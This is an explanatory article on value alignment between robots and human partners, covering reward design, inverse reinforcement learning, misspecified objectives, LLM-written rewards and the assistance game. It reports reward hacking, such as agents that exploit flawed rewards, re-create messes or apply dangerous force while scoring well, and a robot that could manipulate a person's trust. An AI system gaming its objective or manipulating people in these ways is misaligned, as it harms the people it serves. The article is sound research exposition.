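# Value alignment between a robot and a human collaborator whose goals only partly coincide

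## Human-robot teams and the ways their goals can differ

A human-robot team is a person and a robot whose actions together determine the outcome of a task. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, studied one such team searching buildings in a simulated town for threats. A drone scans each building and reports how likely a threat is. The robot then recommends whether to use an armoured vehicle for protection, and the person decides. Deploying the vehicle takes time, but going in without it risks injury. Both work towards a fast search that leaves the person unhurt, but they can still disagree about whether to use the vehicle because the robot's program may put more weight on speed than the person does.

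An objective, or reward function, is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the robot tries to make as large as possible. Features are the measurable aspects of an outcome that the rule counts, here health lost and time lost. A weight sets how much one feature counts relative to the others. For the search team the objective is a weighted sum:

R = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost)

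The person and the robot each have their own weight on health, w, a number between 0 and 1. For the person, the objective is only a model of how they trade injury against delay, whether or not they could state that trade in numbers.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) simulates the same mission with a penalty of 10 for meeting a threat unprotected and a time penalty of 10 for using the vehicle. If the person's w is 0.8 and the robot's is 0.6, they disagree about a building with a 40 percent chance of a threat. By the person's weights, the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2 for going in unprotected and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for using the vehicle, so the person wants the vehicle. By the robot's weights, the penalties are 2.4 and 4, so the robot recommends going straight in. Below a 25 percent chance of a threat, both sets of weights favour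 skipping the vehicle, and above about 67 percent both favour using it. The two goals conflict only at the buildings in between, where the robot correctly computes the best action for its own weights, which differ from the person's.

### From identical goals to opposed ones

If the two objectives have the same features and weights, the team only has to coordinate. The opposite extreme is a zero-sum game, in which one party's gain is exactly the other's loss. Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, sorted physical tasks for two, such as carrying a table or arm wrestling, by the costs each partner tries to keep low. In collaboration, each partner counts the other's errors and effort as costs alongside its own, whereas in competition the other's errors and effort reduce a partner's total cost.

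Most human-robot teams fall between fully shared and fully opposed goals. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that perfectly aligned goals are uncommon and that real relationships almost always mix common and conflicting interests. Pure conflict also looks rare. In a well-known classification of strategic games cited by *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), the vast majority involve either common interests alone or a mixture. A count of possible games is weak evidence of how often each kind arises in a warehouse or a clinic, but it suggests that this middle range is wide.

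Engineers sometimes assume opposed goals on purpose. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) treats the person as an adversary who tries to maximise the robot's cost, because real people inevitably deviate from the robot's model of them. A plan that holds up against the worst possible partner should also hold up against an ordinary surprise. Engineers use this assumption to set safety margins, not to describe what co-workers want.

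### Four kinds of gap

The goal a person writes down for a robot, called the specification, may differ from what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. *Goal Alignment* (2023) finds that people misspecify even simpler goals, which only describe a state for the robot to reach, when they misjudge what the robot can do or which plans it will come up with.

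In other teams, the robot does not yet know its partner's goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen robot whose partner is mixing batter. Pancakes and muffins begin with much the same steps, so the robot cannot yet tell from watching which one to help with. A spoken request can still leave the robot uncertain, since someone who asks for oatmeal has not said what liquid to cook it in, what to put on top or which step comes first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the assistance game to model this situation. In it, the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is.

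The problem is different in the search team, where the robot's and the person's objectives include the same features but give them different weights. The robot could know the person's weights exactly and still maximise its own objective. Bhat and colleagues attribute the difference in weights to the source of each objective. A designer sets the robot's, while the person brings a "personal" one.

Finally, the robot's objective may include an interest of its own or of a third party. An interest of its own may simply be a term, such as battery charge, that is missing from the person's objective. Third parties matter more in practice. Economists study a similar conflict between employers and employees as the principal–agent problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that artificial agents avoid the worst of this problem, because employees have their own desires, whereas a robot would pursue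 the correct objective if people could write it down. This argument holds as long as everyone agrees that the robot should serve only its partner. A rehabilitation robot is a counterexample. Stroke patients regain movement only when they try to move by themselves, as Jarrassé and colleagues note, so a good training robot holds back help that the patient might welcome at the time.

These different gaps can lead a robot to give the same advice. The robot that recommends going straight in at 40 percent may be using a weight of 0.6 for any of four reasons. An engineer may have meant to put safety well ahead of speed but chosen a number that fails to do so. The robot may be using 0.6 as a default because it has no information about this particular person. The designers may have deliberately chosen 0.6 as the right balance, or a commander with a schedule to keep may have asked for it. Better information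 about the person can correct the engineer's mistake and replace the default, but it can't settle the other two cases, where somebody has to decide whose weights should govern the task.

### Inferring what a person wants

Most methods for getting that information start from a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount on later rewards. In a partially observable Markov decision process, some facts about the state are hidden, so the decision maker has to act on probabilities about them. For a robot helper, the hidden fact is often what its partner wants.

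To learn that fact from behaviour, the robot needs a model of how wants turn into actions. The usual one is noisily rational choice, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a) = exp(κ × R(a)) / Σ exp(κ × R(a′))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, R(a) is its expected reward to the person, and the sum runs over all the person's options a′. The rationality coefficient κ sets how reliably the person chooses the option with the highest expected reward. At κ = 0 all options are equally likely, and as κ grows the best one becomes nearly certain. With κ = 1, and leaving out the trust in the robot that Bhat and colleagues add to the model, a person with w = 0.8 uses the vehicle at the 40 percent building about 77 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for a person with w = 0.6.

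This formula has more than one justification, and each implies a different explanation of the person's choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it as the description that assumes the least about a person who settles for options that are, on average, close to the best. In the economic models surveyed in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the person always picks the best option, but for reasons that the observer can only partly see. If those hidden reasons follow a particular probability distribution, the choices look noisy in exactly the same way. An unexpected choice may therefore be a mistake or a sensible response to something the robot has failed to measure, and the robot cannot tell which from the formula alone.

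Bayes' rule turns the model around, from choices back to weights:

P(w | a) ∝ P(a | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gives each possible weight before it sees the person act. P(a | w) comes from the noisily rational model, and P(w | a) is the updated probability. Suppose the robot first gives equal probability to w = 0.8 and w = 0.6, then sees the person use the vehicle at the building with a 40 percent chance of a threat. The probability of 0.8 rises from 50 to about 82 percent. If the chance of a threat had been 90 percent, the same choice would have raised it only to about 55 percent, because almost anyone would use the vehicle there.

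How quickly a robot learns a person's goal therefore depends on what situations it sees them in. Ghose and colleagues use the term critical decision points for situations in which different goals call for different next actions, and they program a robot to steer its partner towards these points. They tested the idea in a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot hunts the person. In both, the robot identified the person's goal earlier and more accurately than it did with the comparison methods. A robot that has learned what someone wants can use that knowledge to help them, as in the cooking task, or to hinder them, as in hide-and-seek.

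Inverse reinforcement learning is the general name for working out a person's objective from what the person does. In its basic form it assumes that the person acts optimally, and it looks for a reward function that satisfies

R(observed behaviour) ≥ R(any alternative)

On this assumption, a person who uses the vehicle at 40 percent must have a w of at least 0.71. If the same person skips it at 20 percent, w can be at most 0.83. The Bayesian version replaces these hard limits with probabilities and updates them after every choice. It can also learn from more than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues show that a spoken instruction, a push on a robot's arm or a press of the off switch can count as a choice from a set of options. Pressing the off switch, for example, shows that the person preferred stopping to whatever the robot was about to do. The largest published application of the method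 that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

However, behaviour alone never determines a single objective. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since no action is then worse than another. Rawat and Rust describe a less trivial family of rewards that all produce the same behaviour in the environment where the observer watched the person, but different behaviour once the environment changes. A robot could thus predict its partner perfectly in one building and still make mistakes in another. Researchers usually address this by assuming a short list of known features, which works only if the list contains what the person cares about.

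The robot's model of the person can also be wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating κ is particularly harmful, and the search example shows why. With κ set at 10, one use of the vehicle at the 40 percent building would push the probability of w = 0.8 above 99.999 percent, although a person with w = 0.6 and a true κ of 1 makes that choice about one time in six. Systematic errors pose a different problem because they do not average out. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports very poor inference when a robot assumes noisy rationality about someone who is in fact short-sighted. It also reports that modeling the right type of error is often enough, even if the degree is wrong. By contrast, the 2022 paper finds that the standard noisy-rationality model can approximate many known biases, provided the robot estimates κ instead of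 assuming it.

Other objections concern the idea of a fixed objective. Earlier methods assume that a person's way of acting doesn't change, which is doubtful for anyone new to a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) denies that human motivation reduces entirely to preferences or reward functions. Treating a person's goals as a fixed objective seems tolerable for a search with two features, but it is harder to accept for a patient who wants to rest now and to walk next year.

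### Two senses of "value alignment"

Researchers use the term "value alignment" for the match between a robot's objective and what people want, but they define it differently. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the definitions, where given, were diverse and often shallow. Two senses matter most in work on human-robot teams.

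In one sense of alignment, the person holds the true objective and the robot is aligned to the extent that it serves that objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term this way, as do Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, whose robots have to discover priorities that only their human commander knows. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines a robot as aligned within a margin ε if, from every starting state, its behaviour earns at most ε less than the best possible behaviour, measured by the person's reward function. Because the test measures behaviour, a robot whose weights differ from the person's can still count as aligned. If the test is applied to single buildings, the robot with w = 0.6 is perfectly aligned with its partner when the chance of a threat is 10 or 90 percent. At 40 percent, its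 advice earns the person 1.2 less than the best possible advice, and in the worst case, just below 67 percent, about 3.3 less.

In the other sense, alignment is how closely two objectives match, with neither treated as the true one. Bhat and colleagues use the term this way when they study what happens as the person's and the robot's reward functions become more or less similar. If the person's objective is the standard of success, a better-aligned robot is better by definition, so an experiment can measure the benefit of alignment only if success is judged by some other standard. Bhat and colleagues doubt that the person's own values are always the best ones for the task.

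## Driving objectives written by experts: why careful programming leaves a gap

Driving seems like an easy task to write an objective for, since nobody disputes that a car should reach its destination without hitting anything. Researchers often train driving software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn more reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving to find out whether their reward functions described good driving. They studied 10 of the papers in depth and asked their authors for missing details.

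They drew up eight sanity checks to find flaws in reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result or example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The function rewards a style of driving as well as its results | 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse gets the higher score | 7 of 9 functions |
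| 3. Risk tolerance | The function accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 functions |
| 4. Loopholes | Training produces bad behaviour that the function rewards | A car in a racing game always keeps to the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term | A function counts progress but not passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | A crash penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car |
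| 7. Trial and error | The designer tunes the function until training goes well | All 8 designs whose authors described the process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as when a drive ends | 9 of 10 papers |

Shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good results, so that the program learns faster. The papers rewarded staying near the middle of the lane, for example, or penalised changing lanes. Such additions can cause bad driving, since a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend shaping methods that are guaranteed to avoid this problem. The best known, published by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, gives every state a score Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount, the additions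 over a whole trip total Φ(end) − Φ(start) whatever the route, so a car gains nothing by driving in circles. Eight of the papers studied in depth used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

### A reward function that favours a crash

An invented reward function shows how the second and third checks work. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 4 points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 4 = 1, while a car that never leaves its parking space scores 0. Knox and colleagues compared the same two drives, and the crash scored higher under 7 of the 9 functions they could test.

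Raising the penalty to 50 repairs the order, since the crash now scores −45. The function may still tolerate far too much risk, however. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving scores the same, on average, as staying parked:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Here 0 = 10p − 45(1 − p), so p is about 0.82, or 4.5 successful trips for every crash. Counting the 5 kilometres driven before the crash, that is one crash every 50 kilometres. For a function this simple, the break-even distance is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who will accept one crash per million kilometres therefore has to set the penalty at a million times the reward per kilometre, and few people would choose that number intuitively.

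Under even the strictest of the nine published functions, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Designers also have a practical reason to keep penalties small, because a program penalized heavily for every early crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can write down the true penalty, begin training with a lower one and raise it as the driving improves.

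These failures are not programming bugs, because the program computes the score correctly. Better training would only make the car better at earning it. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour in reinforcement learning generally to a misspecified task, not a flaw in the algorithm. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, separates failures of performance, such as a car not seeing an obstacle, from failures in which a system optimises a faulty goal too well. Better computer vision reduces the first kind, but he expects progress to make the second kind more serious, because people will use more capable systems where mistakes matter more, and those systems will be better at exploiting any gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

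Tools for running these checks have been slow to appear. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and it describes some of the checks as impractical to do by hand. Nobody can list every undesired behaviour that a reward might encourage in traffic.

### What experts do when they tune rewards

The driving papers don't show whether the experts who wrote their objectives were careless or the job is hard. To test this, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning design a reward for a task with a known correct answer. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps, and its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't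 thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty.

Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple reward function of 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise was correct, and any of the algorithms on offer could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of participants added shaping, and 53 percent submitted a reward function whose best strategy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these functions worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners.

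One participant assigned a reward of 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for being both. These values rank single moments sensibly, but the agent maximises the total. It can stay at the water and collect 0.3 at almost every step, up to 60 points in all, without ever eating. A trip to distant food risks a long walk back at −1.0 per step, so the best strategy under this reward is to drink until time runs out.

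Booth and colleagues think this habit of ranking moments is the main cause of the errors. In the sessions, 83 percent of participants rated how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up. Ranking one state above another doesn't specify how many minutes of one are worth a minute of the other, but the program treats participants' numbers as if they did.

Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular software. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a function that did much better with a standard algorithm. One had tried a reward that scored about 138,000 over training with such an algorithm, but submitted another that scored about 1,000. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned from them.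 When they changed only the discount factor for later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one.

The participants were experts only in a loose sense, since the group included seven undergraduates and only one researcher with a doctorate. An hour is also short, and the study used a single task. On the other hand, the grid is far simpler than a road, and the participants knew exactly what counted as success. For most robots, nobody has such a score to check against, and even a careful author can then leave something out, misjudge the robot, or aim at wants that later change.

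### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for shared resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by decreasing another.

Take a robot with 10 units of effort to divide between speed and care, and suppose that the true value to the person is

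√speed + √care

An even split gives √5 + √5 = 4.47. If the objective rewards speed alone, the robot puts all 10 units into speed, because any unit left in care could earn more reward as speed. The value then drops to √10 = 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result for objectives that always reward more of the attributes they count. If the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum.

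The damage may not show at first. If the robot begins with 2 units of effort on speed and 8 on care, the value is 4.24. Moving effort towards speed raises the value to 4.47 at the even split, and then the value falls. Someone who tested the robot over only the first few steps would conclude that rewarding speed works.

In this example the loss cannot exceed 1.31, because care cannot go below zero. The loss can be unbounded only if an omitted attribute can fall without limit. In addition, for any level of value, the states that are achievable with the available resources and worth at least that much to the person must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

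Suppose care can fall below zero, for instance when the robot wears out its brakes, and the true value is −exp(−speed) − exp(−care), with speed and care still adding up to 10. An even split is then worth about −0.01. With care at −5 the value is −148, and with care at −10 it is about −22,000. If the value were instead speed plus care, every split of the 10 units would be worth 10, and leaving care out of the robot's objective would not lower the value as long as the robot wasted no effort. The harm from an omission therefore depends on whether the person wants a balance. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises indefinitely, whereas a real robot is limited by its top speed and battery.

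Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps everything its objective omits at the present level. This prevents the loss, but in the square-root example it also prevents any gain, because a robot that must keep care at 8 has no effort to spare. It also requires the robot to protect things nobody has listed. In the second, the person keeps changing the objective, rewarding speed until the split is even and then stopping the robot. Their proof that this helps assumes the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The person must also remain able to change the objective. Learning the objective from a person's corrections does not remove the problem, because the list of features the robot learns from may also be incomplete.

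### Being wrong about the robot

A person can also misdirect a robot by misjudging what it can do. In *Goal Alignment*, Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan write a goal as a set of facts to be made true, and they call a stated goal misaligned with the person's real goal if some sequence of actions π exists for which

result(π) includes the stated goal, but result(π) does not include the real goal

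The result is what would happen if the real robot carried out π from its real starting point. The robot could follow every instruction and still not deliver what the person wanted.

In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea and expects it to use good tea leaves. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and tea made from them would meet the stated goal. The user also suggests fetching a ladder, climbing it, taking the good leaves from the top and making the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot cannot climb ladders, so the robot cannot follow this plan, but the plan is still evidence that the user wants the good leaves.

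To use that evidence, the robot simulates the plan in a model of what the user believes. At the end of the simulation, tea has been made from good leaves, but a ladder has also been used and moved. The real goal must lie between the stated goal and this full list of facts. If the robot can make every fact on the list true in its own way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, in the form "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that a general question such as "is that all you need?" would fail, because someone who can't imagine tea without water will never think to mention water.

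The order of the questions depends on how likely each fact is to matter and on how far an answer would settle whether the robot can do the job. For the likelihood, the method applies noisily rational choice to the plan:

p(fact matters) ∝ exp(−β × |length of the user's plan − length of the shortest plan that includes the fact|)

The shortest plan is the one the user believes is shortest, and β plays the same role as the rationality coefficient κ. Someone who would accept any tea has no reason to bother with a ladder, so the long plan suggests that either the good leaves or the ladder itself matters to the user. The robot stops asking when it has a plan that covers every confirmed fact and every fact it has not yet asked about, or when it learns that the user needs something it cannot do. In the tea example, it can go ahead once the user says the ladder is unimportant. Over ten runs, the robot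 asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than 8.

The method needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems. It saved few questions in block-stacking problems, where in one case it asked about an average of 6.4 of the 7 possible facts. No people took part in these tests. The researchers simulated a mistaken user by deleting a condition from each goal and altering the description of the robot, and they gave the robot an exact copy of those mistaken beliefs. In a real kitchen, finding out what the user falsely believes may be harder than finding out what they want.

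Rewards can contain the same kind of error. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine a robot that can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who mixes up the switches will approve only rewards that send the robot to the unsafe state. Their paper, *Expectation Alignment*, uses this example to prove that sometimes no reward function is right under both the person's beliefs and the facts. The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, and the robot could recognise that state, the confusion would do no harm. Knox and colleagues similarly advise designers to measure outcomes instead of prescribing how to reach them.

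The proof limits an earlier remedy proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), in which the robot treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, the robot then acts cautiously instead of applying the reward literally. This helps when the designer has not foreseen a situation, but the robot still looks for a single true reward, and the supervisor with the confused switches does not have one.

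### Wants that change

Even a correct objective can go out of date. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that people's objectives change, partly because a robot's behaviour alters the trust, expectations and comfort of the person working with it. Someone who is losing trust in a robot may want it to move more slowly than they did at first. People may also change their minds partway through a job about how to do it, as partners carrying a table sometimes do.

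Their proposal is a partially observable Markov decision process whose state has two parts. One is the state of the task, e, which the robot can observe. The other is the person's internal state, p, which it has to estimate from cues such as speech, posture and facial expression. Every action can affect both, and so can doing nothing, since a robot that just waits may lose the person's trust. The robot receives two separate rewards:

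R(e, p, a) = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩

The first is for progress on the task and the second for the person's satisfaction. A robot that balances the two might slow down to rebuild trust and make up the time later. The function R stays fixed while p changes, so in this model a conventional objective goes wrong by leaving out the person's state of mind.

So far the evidence is thin. In a small case study, students steered a four-legged Spot robot to a goal after being told to drive either competently or incompetently. Observers who did not know the instructions rated how competent the robot seemed, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This supports the premise that a robot's movements affect what people think of it, but it does not show that the observers wanted anything different from the robot afterwards. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed the literature and reached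 a similar view of alignment as a two-way process that has to be repeated, but their review summarizes what researchers think and does not measure how fast people's wants change.

The proposal also creates a danger, which Tsoi and colleagues call influential inseparability. A robot that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same means to manipulate it. For instance, if satisfaction depends on how results compare with expectations, a robot could raise it by first lowering expectations. Tsoi and colleagues suggest limiting how fast a robot may change a person's trust, but they leave such safeguards to future work. They argue that robots influence people anyway, and that designers can restrain only the influence they model. But a robot that isn't rewarded for satisfaction has no incentive to manipulate it, so modelling a person's state of mind seems safer than rewarding the robot for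 changing it.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists encountered a version of this problem long before robot designers did. A complete contingent contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance, but in practice nobody can write one, because people make drafting mistakes, some terms take too much effort to think through, and others are impossible to enforce. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare writing a contract to designing a reward function, since both require turning intentions into terms that will guide someone or something else. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) draws the implication that a perfectly specified objective would be a complete contingent contract, and therefore an ideal rather than a realistic engineering target.

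Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law, custom and common sense fill them. A courier paid per parcel knows not to drive along the pavement to save time, even though the contract does not mention pavements, and a court would agree. A robot that maximises a written reward has only the written terms. On this view, adding more terms helps less than giving the robot some way to fill gaps as a reasonable employee would, or to consult someone when the terms do not cover a situation.

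Unlike a party to a signed contract, a robot's owner can rewrite the terms at any time without the other's consent. This helps only if the owner notices that something is wrong.

### Better specifications, and language models that write them

Better tools might help people write objectives. One option is a simpler form of instruction, such as goals instead of reward functions. In a preliminary study, *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that users did about equally well with both, although they overwhelmingly preferred goals. Another option is to check reward functions more carefully. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of behaviour, but notes that the measure may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person really believes. For example,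 the supervisor who confused the switches could approve a dangerous reward function that gets a perfect score.

Repairing a hand-written reward looks more promising. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) presents a method that keeps the written reward and learns a correction to it from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. On benchmarks where the written reward leads to bad behaviour, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A rough specification is therefore useful, but the method still needs people's feedback after the specification is written.

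*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) offers the boldest version of the reply. It proposes that people describe what they want in ordinary words and let a language model turn the description into reward code. One of its examples is "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions." The model's general knowledge could well supply something the person forgot to mention. But the code still has to produce a number, which determines how much delay is worth a given reduction in collision risk. The sentence does not specify that tradeoff, so the model has to guess it.

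Reward functions written by language models typically far surpass those written by people, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh. A model proposes several reward functions, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful one.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a model gets only one attempt at designing a reward. The tests used small grid worlds where an agent must, for example, find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The two most common errors were misreading what the program's data meant and "reward flooding", in which the agent keeps collecting bonuses without finishing the task. Reward flooding is also what kept Booth's agent at the water. On one task, a single attempt succeeded 31.2 percent of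 the time, and up to three rounds of diagnosis and revision raised this to 86.7 percent. Much of the gain seems to have come from describing the common errors to the model. When Wang and colleagues gave three models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5, those warnings from the start, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from the extra rounds.

The diagnosis also needs a reliable measure of success. One of its rules flags a reward function when the agent earns a lot of reward but rarely completes the task. Diagnostics of this kind raised false alarms in walking and running tasks, which have no clear endpoint. Satisfying a person is more like those tasks than like opening a door, where success is easy to define.

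*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested what happens when the measure of success is incomplete. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained agents earned at least three-quarters of the benchmark's reward, and both human raters judged the movements of all 9 unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The robot did poorly on a separate score in the same benchmark, which was based on human preferences.

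Human ratings of the videos suggest why a final inspection by a person may not catch such failures. The raters' judgements of whether an agent had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for helping patients, where the force of contact is hard to see on video. These figures are rough, because there were only two raters, both authors of the study. The study recommends giving any automatic judge the hidden quantities it needs, such as speed or force, so someone must first work out which quantities matter to the patient.

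## The paperclip game: a robot that must learn the goal from its partner

If nobody can write down a complete objective in advance, a robot could start the job without one and learn it from its partner. The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is based on this idea, and both partners in it receive the person's reward. Someone's behaviour in the morning may show that they want coffee. A robot that copied their objective would try to get coffee for itself, while a robot in an assistance game would try to get it for them.

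The paper's main example is about making office supplies. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, retells it as the paperclip game in *Human Compatible* (2019). A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows.

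| Part of an assistance game | In the paperclip game |
|---|---|
| States of the world, S | The stock of paperclips and staples, and whose turn it is |
| The person's actions, A_H | 2 paperclips, 1 of each, or 2 staples |
| The robot's actions, A_R | 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| Transition probabilities, T: how likely each next state is after a pair of actions | The stock always grows by the items made |
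| Possible goals, Θ | Every θ from 0 to 1 |
| Shared reward, R | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
| Starting probabilities, P₀, for the state and the goal | Every θ is equally likely |
| Discount on later rewards, γ | None |

Both partners know these starting probabilities and see the state and each other's actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and only the person's policy can depend on θ. The best solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward.

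### Where 0.446 and 0.554 come from

The reward is linear in θ, so the robot needs only its average estimate of θ, here called m. To the robot, 90 paperclips are worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50 whatever m is. So it should make 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, 90 staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

A person who acts as if alone compares only 2θ, 1 and 2(1 − θ). They make two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. At exactly 0.5, both options tie with making one of each. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two paperclips concludes that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, so m = 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips. After two staples it makes 90 staples, and after one of each it takes θ to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

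A person who knows how the robot will respond should count its output too. The totals are then:

two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

one of each: 1 + 50 = 51

two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

Making one of each is now best when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or 0.446 and 0.554. A person with θ = 0.49 earns 1.02 on their own turn by making two staples, compared with 1 for making one of each. But making two staples leads the robot to make 90 staples, for a total of 46.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 on their own turn and get a total of 51.

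The robot's best responses stay the same when the person adopts this rule. If the person makes one of each, m is still 0.5. If the person makes two paperclips, m is about 0.78, so making 90 paperclips is still the best reply. Neither partner can do better by changing policy alone, so the two policies are in equilibrium.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to prove that acting as an expert would when alone is not always the best way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects the person to act that way. In this game, teaching adds little on average because only 11 percent of the possible values of θ fall between the thresholds. The average total over all values of θ is about 69.3 with a person who teaches and 69 with one who acts as if alone. It would be 51.5 if the robot learned nothing and always made 50 of each.

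Teaching can matter more when the goal has more parts. In a simulation by the same researchers, a person steers a robot around a map, and the robot must then act alone from a random position. An expert demonstration went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. An instructive route also visited the other valuable area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, instructive routes gave better results on every measure. The robot did best when it assumed the person was moderately rational. If it assumes perfect rationality, many different goals predict the same route, so the person can't show the robot which of them is right.

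### Teaching and expecting to be taught

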